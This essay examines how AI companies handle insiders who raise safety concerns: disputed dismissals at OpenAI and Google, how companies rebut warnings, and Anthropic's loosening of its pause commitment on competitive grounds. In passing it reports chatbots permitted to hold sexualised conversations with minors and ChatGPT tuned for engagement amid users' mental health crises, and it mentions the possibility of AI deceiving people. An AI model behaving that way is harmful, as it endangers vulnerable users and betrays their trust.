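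Aschenbrenner and Balesni tell similar stories, two years apart. Each says he removed the sensitive parts of a document and shared it with outside experts, as people in his position normally did. This suggests that OpenAI's managers may apply a stricter rule than its safety teams follow. But Aschenbrenner's case also slightly weakens the 2026 researchers' appeal to the company's norms, because it had publicly shown that following those norms might not protect them.

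Google's parting with Timnit Gebru in December 2020 is an older case that concerned a research paper more than a leak. Gebru co-led the company's Ethical AI team and had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if they were not met. Google ended her employment immediately.

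Both sides agree that this exchange took place. Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. Google also objected to an e-mail she had sent to an internal group criticising the company.

They also disagreed about the paper. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that it ignored relevant work and that she had submitted it for internal review too late. Her colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at very short notice. An academic conference published the paper in March 2021, which is good evidence that it met the field's usual standard, though Dean could have sincerely thought it was weak.

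In February 2021 Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, for allegedly moving confidential documents out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been using software to search her own e-mail for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. An employee who tries to document retaliation may therefore give the company grounds to dismiss them for breaching confidentiality.

### Telling a genuine breach from a pretext

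A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one. A genuine breach of the rules can still be a pretext if the company would have overlooked it in an employee who had not raised concerns. The company's case therefore requires both that the employee broke a rule and that the company would have dismissed a quieter employee for the same thing. Five kinds of evidence bear on the second requirement.

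A dismissal soon after a complaint is weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee complains often. Suppose an employee raises one serious concern in three years and is dismissed within a month. If the two events were unrelated, the chance of the concern falling in that particular month would be about 1 in 36, so the timing can multiply the odds that the stated reason is a pretext by as much as 36. If a safety researcher raises concerns in four months out of five, a concern would precede an unrelated dismissal 80% of the time, so the timing can multiply the odds by at most 1.25. Starting from even odds, the probability of a pretext could rise to 97% in the first case but only 56% in the second. The OpenAI researchers were much closer to the second case because finding problems was their job.

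**Treatment of comparable breaches.** If ten people shared similar documents and the company dismissed only the one who had embarrassed it, the breach was probably a pretext for the dismissal. How a company treated comparable breaches may be the most informative evidence, but outsiders almost never have it. The dispute over Gebru's paper is a partial exception, because her colleagues knew how Google had treated other late submissions.

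**Prior authorisation.** An employee whose manager approved a disclosure has a strong defence, but only if the approval covered what the employee shared. Permission to work with METR does not necessarily include permission to send it a particular file.

A company that records its reasons for a dismissal at the time finds it harder to change them later. Public silence is weaker evidence against an employer, because lawyers tend to advise companies to say little about former staff, whether or not the company has a good case.

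An independent outside reviewer with access to the documents could check all of the above without publishing them. The reviewer has to be free to reach an unwelcome conclusion, and somebody has to report at least the result. Google reviewed its handling of Gebru's exit and changed some procedures afterwards, but did not publish its findings.

The table applies these five tests to the 2026 dismissals.

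| Evidence | What is public | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | News of the dismissals came about a month after METR's report and the article in The Information | When OpenAI learned of the alleged breaches and began to investigate |
| Comparable breaches | Nothing | How OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material or opened a message by mistake |
| Prior authorisation | Korbak's role included talking to METR; Balesni says that senior people supported his work; Wang says that OpenAI gave her the e-mail access | Whether anyone approved the specific disclosures |
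| Written reasons | Korbak says that he received his only verbally; OpenAI's public statements are general | Whether OpenAI has written findings on each person, and what they contain |
| Independent review | OpenAI says that it investigated thoroughly | Who investigated, whether any outsider checked the result, and how the three oversight bodies answered the letter |

The researchers' strongest argument is that they had prior authorisation. Their claims about it are specific, and OpenAI could easily contradict them if they were false. The board members and executives who dealt with Balesni know whether they supported his work, and Wang's requests to the IT department and her report to the executive should have left records. People who expect a dispute over the facts do not usually volunteer such details. But these details come only from the researchers, and they cover only the allegations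 the researchers knew about.

None of this shows whether the dismissals were retaliation. Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, argue the case shows that letting AI companies police themselves is dangerous. That seems too strong if it means that OpenAI punished people for raising concerns, since nobody outside the company can know this yet. Their argument works better as a point about procedure, because OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it, judged it and decided how much to reveal. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, similarly argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. "Alone" is an exaggeration, because the public also learned from METR's report and the researchers' letter, but METR too depended on what OpenAI gave it.

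Some disputed dismissals involve no confidential information. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, after she opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company says she discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Prior authorisation is irrelevant to this kind of allegation, but the other four tests still apply.

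### Retaliation in other industries

The best-known figure on retaliation against whistleblowers comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), which studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82% of cases where a named employee had brought the fraud to light, the employee said that their employer had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their responsibilities.

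That figure probably overstates the risk to a typical whistleblower. It excludes people who stayed anonymous, who are harder to punish, and, like Beri and Baker's sample, it misses complaints that managers quietly resolved. Some employees also become publicly known only because they sue over how their employer treated them. The figure also relies on what the employees alleged, which is what is in dispute at OpenAI. A study of exposed frauds also misses any employee whom a company managed to silence, which creates some bias in the other direction, but this seems unlikely to cancel out the rest.

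Surveys of the whole workforce avoid much of this problem. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both surveys, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report said they had experienced reprisals or threats. Federal employees have stronger job protection than most AI researchers, so the share may be higher at AI companies.

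The true rate of retaliation against identified whistleblowers in the private sector could plausibly lie anywhere between these two figures. Even at the lower figure, retaliation would be common enough that a company's denial should not settle the question. But neither figure gives the probability that a particular dismissal was retaliation, because that also depends on how often companies dismiss people for real breaches of confidentiality, which AI companies do not publish.

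### Effects on colleagues

A dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking even if the company had a good reason for it, because they may not see the evidence behind the decision. Korbak and colleagues wrote that conduct OpenAI had considered normal a month earlier now seemed to be grounds for sudden dismissal, which left everyone guessing what was acceptable. In a post quoted by Forlini, Wang told the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

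The three presumably still know people at OpenAI, so their impression is some evidence. But they have an interest in the claim, and there is no public survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the dismissals to check it against.

OpenAI has faced similar complaints before. Daniel Kokotajlo described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what they could publish. The *Right to Warn* letter, which VentureBeat reprinted that June, fits his description because all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

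By the summer of 2026, many more people were willing to take a public position. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than accusing one's managers of something specific, and these employees signed before the October dismissals.

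Research from other industries supports the idea that fear of losing a job discourages whistleblowing. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared US states that raised their unemployment benefits at different times. Employees made more complaints to the federal workplace safety regulator when higher benefits reduced the financial loss from losing a job. Unemployment benefits matter little to a well-paid AI researcher who can find another job quickly, but the prospect of losing unvested shares or access to the most advanced models might similarly discourage them from reporting.

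A controversial dismissal can also provoke people to speak. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter protesting the company's treatment of Gebru. Insiders continued to talk to reporters after October 2026, as Mills's article the following month shows.

These examples are compatible with a serious chilling effect, because fear may change whom people talk to as well as whether they talk. A researcher who no longer dares to call METR openly might secretly contact a journalist instead. That would be worse for OpenAI, which would lose control of the information, and probably worse for safety, because METR is better able than a reporter to judge a technical claim.

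The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would be useful regardless of who is right about the dismissals. Careful employees could keep talking to evaluators without guessing what is allowed, and the company could more easily prove a real breach.

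## Reassurance, denial and claims that the warning is not relevant

Firing an employee does not settle whether the employee was right, so the company usually still has to respond to the claim itself, often to a reporter and at short notice.

Companies usually reply that the facts are wrong, that they were right but are now out of date, that they don't bear on safety, or that the company's general record answers the concern. Any of these can be true, but each needs its own kind of evidence. Instead of providing it, many companies offer a statement that would fit almost any allegation.

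Some give no reply at all, which leaves the insider's account as the only one available.

### The facts are wrong

Outsiders can check a factual denial more easily than any other reply, provided that it contains details.

OpenAI gave a fairly good reassurance in 2024, when some employees complained that it had rushed the safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a launch date that May. According to Sun Journal, a company representative answered that the testing team had the full support of top executives. He said he had realised in April that time would be tight, and had agreed a fallback plan with the executives. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs before the model was ready and lined up human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

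Messages from April and the evaluators' invoices would confirm most of this. If it is accurate, it rebuts the claim that OpenAI did not prepare, but it does not show that the tests were thorough enough for the time available. The fallback plan would have helped only if the tests could catch an alarming result. The representative also conceded part of the complaint by saying the timing was tight.

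A denial without evidence is worth much less. Madhyamam recounts an allegation that Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board, which was set up to review systems before release. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had.

Shaw may have believed the denial, because spokespeople depend on what colleagues tell them. But Microsoft's records would have shown which model it was running, so somebody could have checked before he spoke. The reversal confirmed what the insiders had said about the model, though it is not evidence that the test harmed anyone.

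### The facts are right but out of date

A company that says it has fixed the problem admits that there was one. The best evidence of a fix would be measurements of the problem before and after, made with the same method. Even a fix that works doesn't show how the problem arose or whether the same process is producing others.

In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, which permitted romantic or suggestive conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real, but its spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that those passages "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies, and have been removed". Stone also told The Verge that the document contained hundreds of examples and notes, separate from the policies, in which teams were grappling with hypothetical scenarios.

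Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The removal amounts to a reply that the warning is out of date, but the passages were current when Reuters asked.

The word "erroneous" is harder to accept. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* reports that the document ran to more than 200 pages and that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. Reviewers can miss a bad example in a document that long, but the guidelines also specified which descriptions of children under 13 were unacceptable. This suggests that somebody had considered where to draw the line and had drawn it in the wrong place. Stone did not explain who had added the notes or how long they had been there.

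Meta declined to share the new guidelines, which could have supported its reply. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Stone also acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently and had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. Deleting the passages could not have fully fixed the problem, because the chatbots had not been reliably following the rules.

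OpenAI made a similar claim that October, when Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. Critics had been warning that the chatbot could worsen users' mental health problems, and Altman said that OpenAI had dealt with the serious problems and had better safety tools. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at the company, challenged Altman's claim in The New York Times. In remarks that GMX reported, he asked what "the actual basis" was for believing that OpenAI had fixed the problems, and what the public could do except take the company's word for it.

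Adler had good reason to want numbers, because OpenAI could truthfully call a problem "mitigated" while it still harmed a very large number of people. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users. If OpenAI cut the rate of a problem by 80%, from five users in a thousand to one in a thousand, it would still affect 800,000 people a week.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler's essay directly. Later reporting partly strengthened his case. According to The Decoder's summary, a New York Times investigation found that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to increase engagement. It also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. This is strong evidence that the original problem was serious, but much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI's later fixes worked.

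Adler also argued that the case mattered beyond erotica. In the essay, reprinted as The New York Times' *Moral hazard*, he wrote that mental health harms are visible and measurable, while an AI system's deception of people may not be. Outsiders have little reason to trust a company's assurances about harms they cannot measure if it cannot show that it has fixed a measurable one.

### The facts do not bear on safety

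A company that calls a warning irrelevant has to show that nobody would be in more danger even if the facts were exactly as the insider described. In practice, companies often respond to a similar claim that is easier to rebut.

Altman did something similar before Adler's essay appeared. He told critics of the erotica decision, including the billionaire Mark Cuban, that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks erotica is immoral, but it would not answer Adler's objection that sexual conversations might harm users who were already unwell. Someone who believes adults should read whatever they like could share that concern and want to see the test results first.

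OpenAI did reply in the similar case of Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next, she argued that advertising built on users' conversations could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, she wrote, partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She did not think advertising was unethical, and she wrote that it could help pay for people who cannot afford a subscription.

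OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN (2026). According to heise's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*, the company told the BBC that advertising served its mission by making AI more accessible, that it treated conversations as confidential, and that it would "never sell your data to advertisers".

Hitzig had already granted the point about access, and she had not accused OpenAI of selling data. A company can exploit private conversations for advertising without selling them, because advertisers only have to supply the advertisements and the company can decide who sees them. ChatGPT works in roughly this way. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* describes how the system turns the context of a conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching advertisements. A language model also interprets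 the conversation and suggests candidate advertisements. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about selling data without reducing the risk that Hitzig described.

A more relevant reply would have addressed who can stop OpenAI from changing its rules. Hitzig had suggested some answers, including a board with independent experts and users' representatives that would have binding authority over how the company uses conversations for advertising. OpenAI could have said that such a board would be slow or impractical, which might be true.

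Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned the same week. In his public letter he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes another line about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work on AI safety, and pointed out that he was not the head of safety or in charge of the company's broader safeguards.

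This correction is useful because a reader who heard that Anthropic's head of safety had quit would naturally assume he had seen everything. It doesn't show whether the pressures were real, and someone who leads one safety team can notice pressure on that team. But Anthropic had very little to rebut, because Sharma did not give his reasons for leaving and CNN found only vague references to the company in his letter. If he had named a test managers skipped or a safeguard they weakened, Anthropic would have had to confirm it, deny it or visibly avoid it.

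### The general record answers the concern

A company can also point to its past work, its policies or its commitment to safety. A good record should make outsiders less worried by a single complaint, but it is evidence about the company's average decision, and insiders usually complain about a particular decision or a recent change. The record is most useful when it covers the same kind of decision and the company publishes enough detail for outsiders to compare the cases.

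In the June 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that stifle criticism about risks, to set up a confidential channel for concerns, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed (VCPost, *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning*, 2024).

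The companies could not easily have called the risks irrelevant because, as the signatories pointed out, AI companies had already acknowledged them, including the risk of human extinction. OpenAI instead told The New York Times that it was proud of its track record on capable and safe systems and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It neither accepted nor refused any of the four requests, although each was specific enough to answer with a yes or a no. Google declined to comment.

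A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI announced a new Safety and Security Committee that included many of its board members, as VentureBeat noted. The committee could improve the company's decisions, but it did little for an employee who thought the board itself was wrong, which is the situation the fourth request was meant to cover.

OpenAI has done more than its first reply suggested. It released former staff from non-disparagement clauses and later published a whistleblowing policy, which together largely met the first two requests. It has not granted the fourth, since it still treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

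Microsoft pointed to its procedures when Shane Jones, one of its engineering leads, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the company's board in March 2024. Jones claimed that the image generator Copilot Designer had "systemic issues", CNN's Duffy reported. He said it could add harmful content, including sexualised images of women, to a picture even when the user's prompt was innocuous. He also objected that Microsoft was marketing the tool as safe, even for children, and wrote that he had spent three months urging the company to withdraw it until there were better safeguards.

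In reply, Shaw told The Verge that Microsoft was "committed to addressing any and all concerns employees have in accordance with" its policies. This is a weak answer to Jones, who says he has already complained for three months. It is also weak because he had earlier posted an open letter about the underlying model on LinkedIn and took it down after Microsoft's lawyers reportedly asked him to.

Jones's claim was also the easiest of these to test, because anyone could type a request into the tool and look at the picture. The Verge did so and got similar images. This is good evidence that the problem existed, but it doesn't show how common it was. If one innocent request in a thousand produced a harmful image, a tester who tried 50 would have about a 5% chance of seeing one. Microsoft could have run many thousands of ordinary requests and published the share that produced harmful images, which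 would have settled most of the dispute whether that share was high or low.

### Altman and Brockman's reply to Jan Leike

OpenAI's best-known reassurance followed Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024. Leike had led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, who left the same week. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

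Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied the next day, Saturday. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces their post, and the table covers all 23 sentences of it in order. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system as capable as a person. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check.

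| Sentences | What Altman and Brockman wrote | Does it answer Leike? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | They thank Leike and offer to explain their overall strategy | No |
| 3–4 | OpenAI raised awareness of AGI, called early for international governance and helped pioneer the assessment of catastrophic risks | Barely, because he was complaining about the past few months |
| 5–7 | Making new technology safe is hard; OpenAI worked to release GPT-4 safely and has since improved its monitoring | In part: this is some evidence against general neglect, but it concerns a product already on sale |
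| 8–10 | The future will be harder, safety work must keep up, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework to help | In part: a framework is a process, but adopting one does not show that managers follow it |
| 11–13 | Future systems will be more deeply integrated with the world and will act for their users | No |
| 14–15 | Making them safe will take an enormous amount of foundational work, including on scalable oversight | In part: they agree that such research matters, but do not say who will do it |
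| 16 | They do not know when OpenAI will reach its safety bar, and "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" | Yes, on products, though only as a promise |
| 17–18 | Nobody can foresee everything, so OpenAI needs rigorous testing, careful thought and strong security | No, since Leike would agree |
| 19 | OpenAI will keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales" | In part: this covers long-term research, but gives no amount |
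| 20–23 | OpenAI works with governments, learns from experience, takes its role seriously and weighs feedback | No |

Sentence 16 is the best part of the reply. If OpenAI later delayed a model for safety reasons, that would count in its favour, and if it never did, people could fairly ask why. But Altman and Brockman did not say what the safety bar was, so nobody outside the company could tell whether a release met it.

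None of the 23 sentences mentions compute, the easiest of Leike's complaints to check. He gave no figures either, and a company might not want to discuss its budgets on social media. But when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it publicly promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

Three days after the reply, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Kahn's half a dozen sources said senior managers had also routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. By then it had disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned them within the company.

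One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the promised 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the last. An investigation by The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That could have been on schedule if most of the 20% was due in the last year.

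OpenAI could technically have used this defence, but it would not have been very persuasive. Few readers of the original announcement would have expected almost all of the compute to arrive in the fourth year, and the company disbanded the team in the first year.

### Where the insider may be mistaken

Insiders see only part of a company. Leike's team knew that managers had turned down its requests, but it may not have known how often they turned down other teams. Chips were scarce, and a product team with the same rate of refusals might have felt just as neglected. Showing that safety research was refused more often than other work would require comparing refusals across teams, and only OpenAI has those figures.

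Kahn's sources also disagreed about the history of the shortage. Five said it had grown worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman and Altman returned. Another said the team had faced it from the start. If the shortage existed from the start, it is less likely that executives were punishing Sutskever's team, but the original promise looks worse.

An insider can also mistake a disagreement about research priorities for a danger. Kahn describes Altman and Brockman's approach as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. Competent researchers can prefer either. Someone who has spent years on making future models safe will tend to see a move towards testing as neglect, while managers may see it as spending the safety budget where it does most good. Leike's complaint about compute is stronger because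 it involves a public promise, which a company still has to account for when it changes its mind about research.

Forecasts are the hardest claims for either side to prove. Hitzig predicted that the first ads in ChatGPT would probably follow OpenAI's principles, which require the company to label ads, keep them below the answers and prevent them from influencing what the chatbot says. She thought later ads might not, because a growing advertising business would give the company strong incentives to override its rules. Her main precedent was Facebook, which promised users a vote on policy changes and later stopped holding the votes.

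The evidence so far is mixed, and some of it favours OpenAI. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the system chose advertisements from the current conversation, not from past chats or stored memories. This is much narrower than using everything a person has ever told ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also selects advertisements separately from the system that writes the answers. This fits its promise that advertisements won't influence answers, but it wouldn't prevent the company from training ChatGPT to prolong conversations so that people see more advertisements. In October, OpenAI said in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that the programme was still following its principles.

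OpenAI has changed other rules in the direction that Hitzig feared. When it introduced advertising, it said that it would not show advertisements to people discussing "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health, or politics", as TheBlaze reported. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance advertisements and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. This need not break the earlier promise, which limited the conversations where advertisements could appear rather than what advertisers could sell. For example, OpenAI could keep that promise and still show a vitamin advertisement beside a conversation about holidays.

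The incentive has grown. By the end of August, advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform. Eight months is too short a time to judge Hitzig's forecast. It would look right if OpenAI began to use people's old conversations to target ads or let advertisers affect the answers, and increasingly wrong if the main rules survived several more years of growth.

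## How companies appeal to competition with rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic added to its official policy the argument that slowing down alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead. The company used this argument to justify dropping a promise to halt development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### The four premises

The argument usually has four premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI, whatever this company does.
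2. A rival would build it less safely.
3. A company at the frontier has influence over safety, because it can study the most capable models, set an example to other developers and get a hearing from governments.
4. A company that slows down alone loses that influence.

Even if all four are true, the conclusion follows only if the company's influence reduces the danger more than its work increases it, including by pushing rivals to move faster. Companies rarely explain how they weigh these two effects.

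Employees can judge some of these premises better than others. A safety researcher has no special authority on whether powerful AI is coming regardless of what one company does, because that is a forecast about the whole industry. But staff can see what their employer does with its position at the frontier. Jan Leike, for example, complained that OpenAI left his safety team short of computing power. His complaint bears on the argument because a company's lead does little for safety if the company neglects its safety research.

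The argument also assumes that a company should judge its actions by their effect on total risk. Someone could accept the other premises and still think it wrong to build something that might kill everyone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes a commentator who noticed that critics of Anthropic's decision tended to talk about broken promises and duties, while its defenders talked about consequences.

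### American rivals, China and investors

The pressure can come from different places, and the remedy depends on which one a company means.

The rival is often another American developer. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A national law binding every American developer would largely remove this reason not to slow down.

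A national law would not remove the fear of China. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American companies and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would let Chinese developers take the lead. By that reasoning, a national law could even look harmful, since it would restrain only American developers. OpenAI made a related argument in a March 2025 submission to the White House, where it warned of China's progress and asked for relief from state AI laws.

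A company that makes both arguments can tell its staff that it can't slow down without regulation, and tell the government that regulation would help China. The two positions are consistent only if the company wants an international agreement.

Investors and customers are the third source of pressure. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth depends on the same shares. Mark Zuckerberg made a purely commercial argument for speed in September 2025, when he said, in reference to investment rather than safety tests, that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars was a smaller risk for Meta than being too slow to build superintelligence.

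The commercial version of the appeal to competition is, by itself, an argument from self-interest. It becomes a safety argument only if the company needs the money to pay for safety work that nobody else would do.

### Early statements

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

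A clause in OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with a leading rival that is careful about safety. If the rival is careless, OpenAI can argue that it should keep competing. OpenAI itself judges whether the rival is careful, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it isn't. It does not appear ever to have invoked the clause.

Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, used the competition argument as a reason to enter the race. They reasoned that if powerful AI was coming anyway, it was better to have safety-minded developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Elon Musk made a similar argument when he launched xAI in 2023. He said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

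The argument also came up when researchers first designed policies for pausing. In 2023 the evaluator METR proposed that developers write an exception into these policies, in case cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead. In that situation, a company could continue only after exhausting other options, such as pressing hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

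### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required higher levels for more capable models. In the policy's best-known sentence, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic committed "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures.

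Anthropic has widened the exceptions in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) over time. As Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could justify loosening them. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made this exception the general policy.

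The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the last version before the change, which Anthropic adopted in May 2025. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop or delay | If a model in training needs ASL-3 security that is not ready, "we will pause training" | If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic cannot yet match them |
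| How rivals can change this | If a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk, Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic need not delay once it no longer believes that it has a significant lead, or if it lacks strong evidence that every close competitor is safe |
| What Anthropic owes the public if it continues | It must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | It must publish Risk Reports that explain why the benefits justify the risks |
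| Protecting model weights from governments | A future requirement for Anthropic, never defined in detail | A recommendation for the whole industry, which "we cannot commit to following" alone |

Both versions make Anthropic's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

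Anthropic's new policy requires it to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, or strong evidence about every close competitor. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge this. In a close race with even one secretive rival, neither condition would be met. That is roughly the situation that worries insiders. Both conditions cover only "highly capable" models, such as those that could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

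Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made explicit in an April 2026 policy update (Anthropic, 2026). But an employee has much less to appeal to when the company is free to pause than when it has promised to. Under the old policy, a researcher could report that the company was training a model without the required security, whereas under the new one they would often have to argue that it had used poor judgement.

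### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's new policy describes the difficulty as a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It was predicting this outcome, and said the situation had not yet arisen.

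In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. First, its test results had become ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the highest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable governments as "currently not possible".

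Some of these reasons depend on competition more than others. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the thresholds. A safeguard that nobody can yet build would normally be a reason to wait, and becomes a reason to continue only if rivals won't wait either. Anthropic therefore relies on competition for much of its case, even though it listed other problems. The company was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

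Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller defence in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to secure the models against government-backed thieves by then without pausing, potentially for years. This put enormous pressure on the company to conclude that its models had not reached the thresholds. He did not think it had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

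That is a good argument against the old policy, because an expensive promise can distort the assessments that trigger it. But a law with expensive consequences could distort them too, unless outsiders did the assessments. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a strong financial interest in the company's growth.

Karnofsky disagrees with the official explanation on one point. It describes the race as a collective action problem, which implies that the companies would all prefer to slow down together. Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies, which he declined to name, are not far behind the frontier and would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a voluntary agreement would probably fail, and only enforceable rules could slow the whole industry.

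He wrote that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might someday be Anthropic's best option, depending on the evidence and the politics at the time.

### Reactions to the change

Anthropic's staff had described the old promise as firm. In an earlier exchange quoted by thezvi, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of AI companies, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving this impression, although the company had always been able to revise the policy.

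After the change, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that they would never change. His colleague Sam Bowman defended the revision as an attempt to find commitments that would still have an effect, and admitted that Anthropic had misjudged how the political environment would develop. Karnofsky reports a fair amount of debate inside the company about whether its new safety goals, which are public but not binding, would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a halt.

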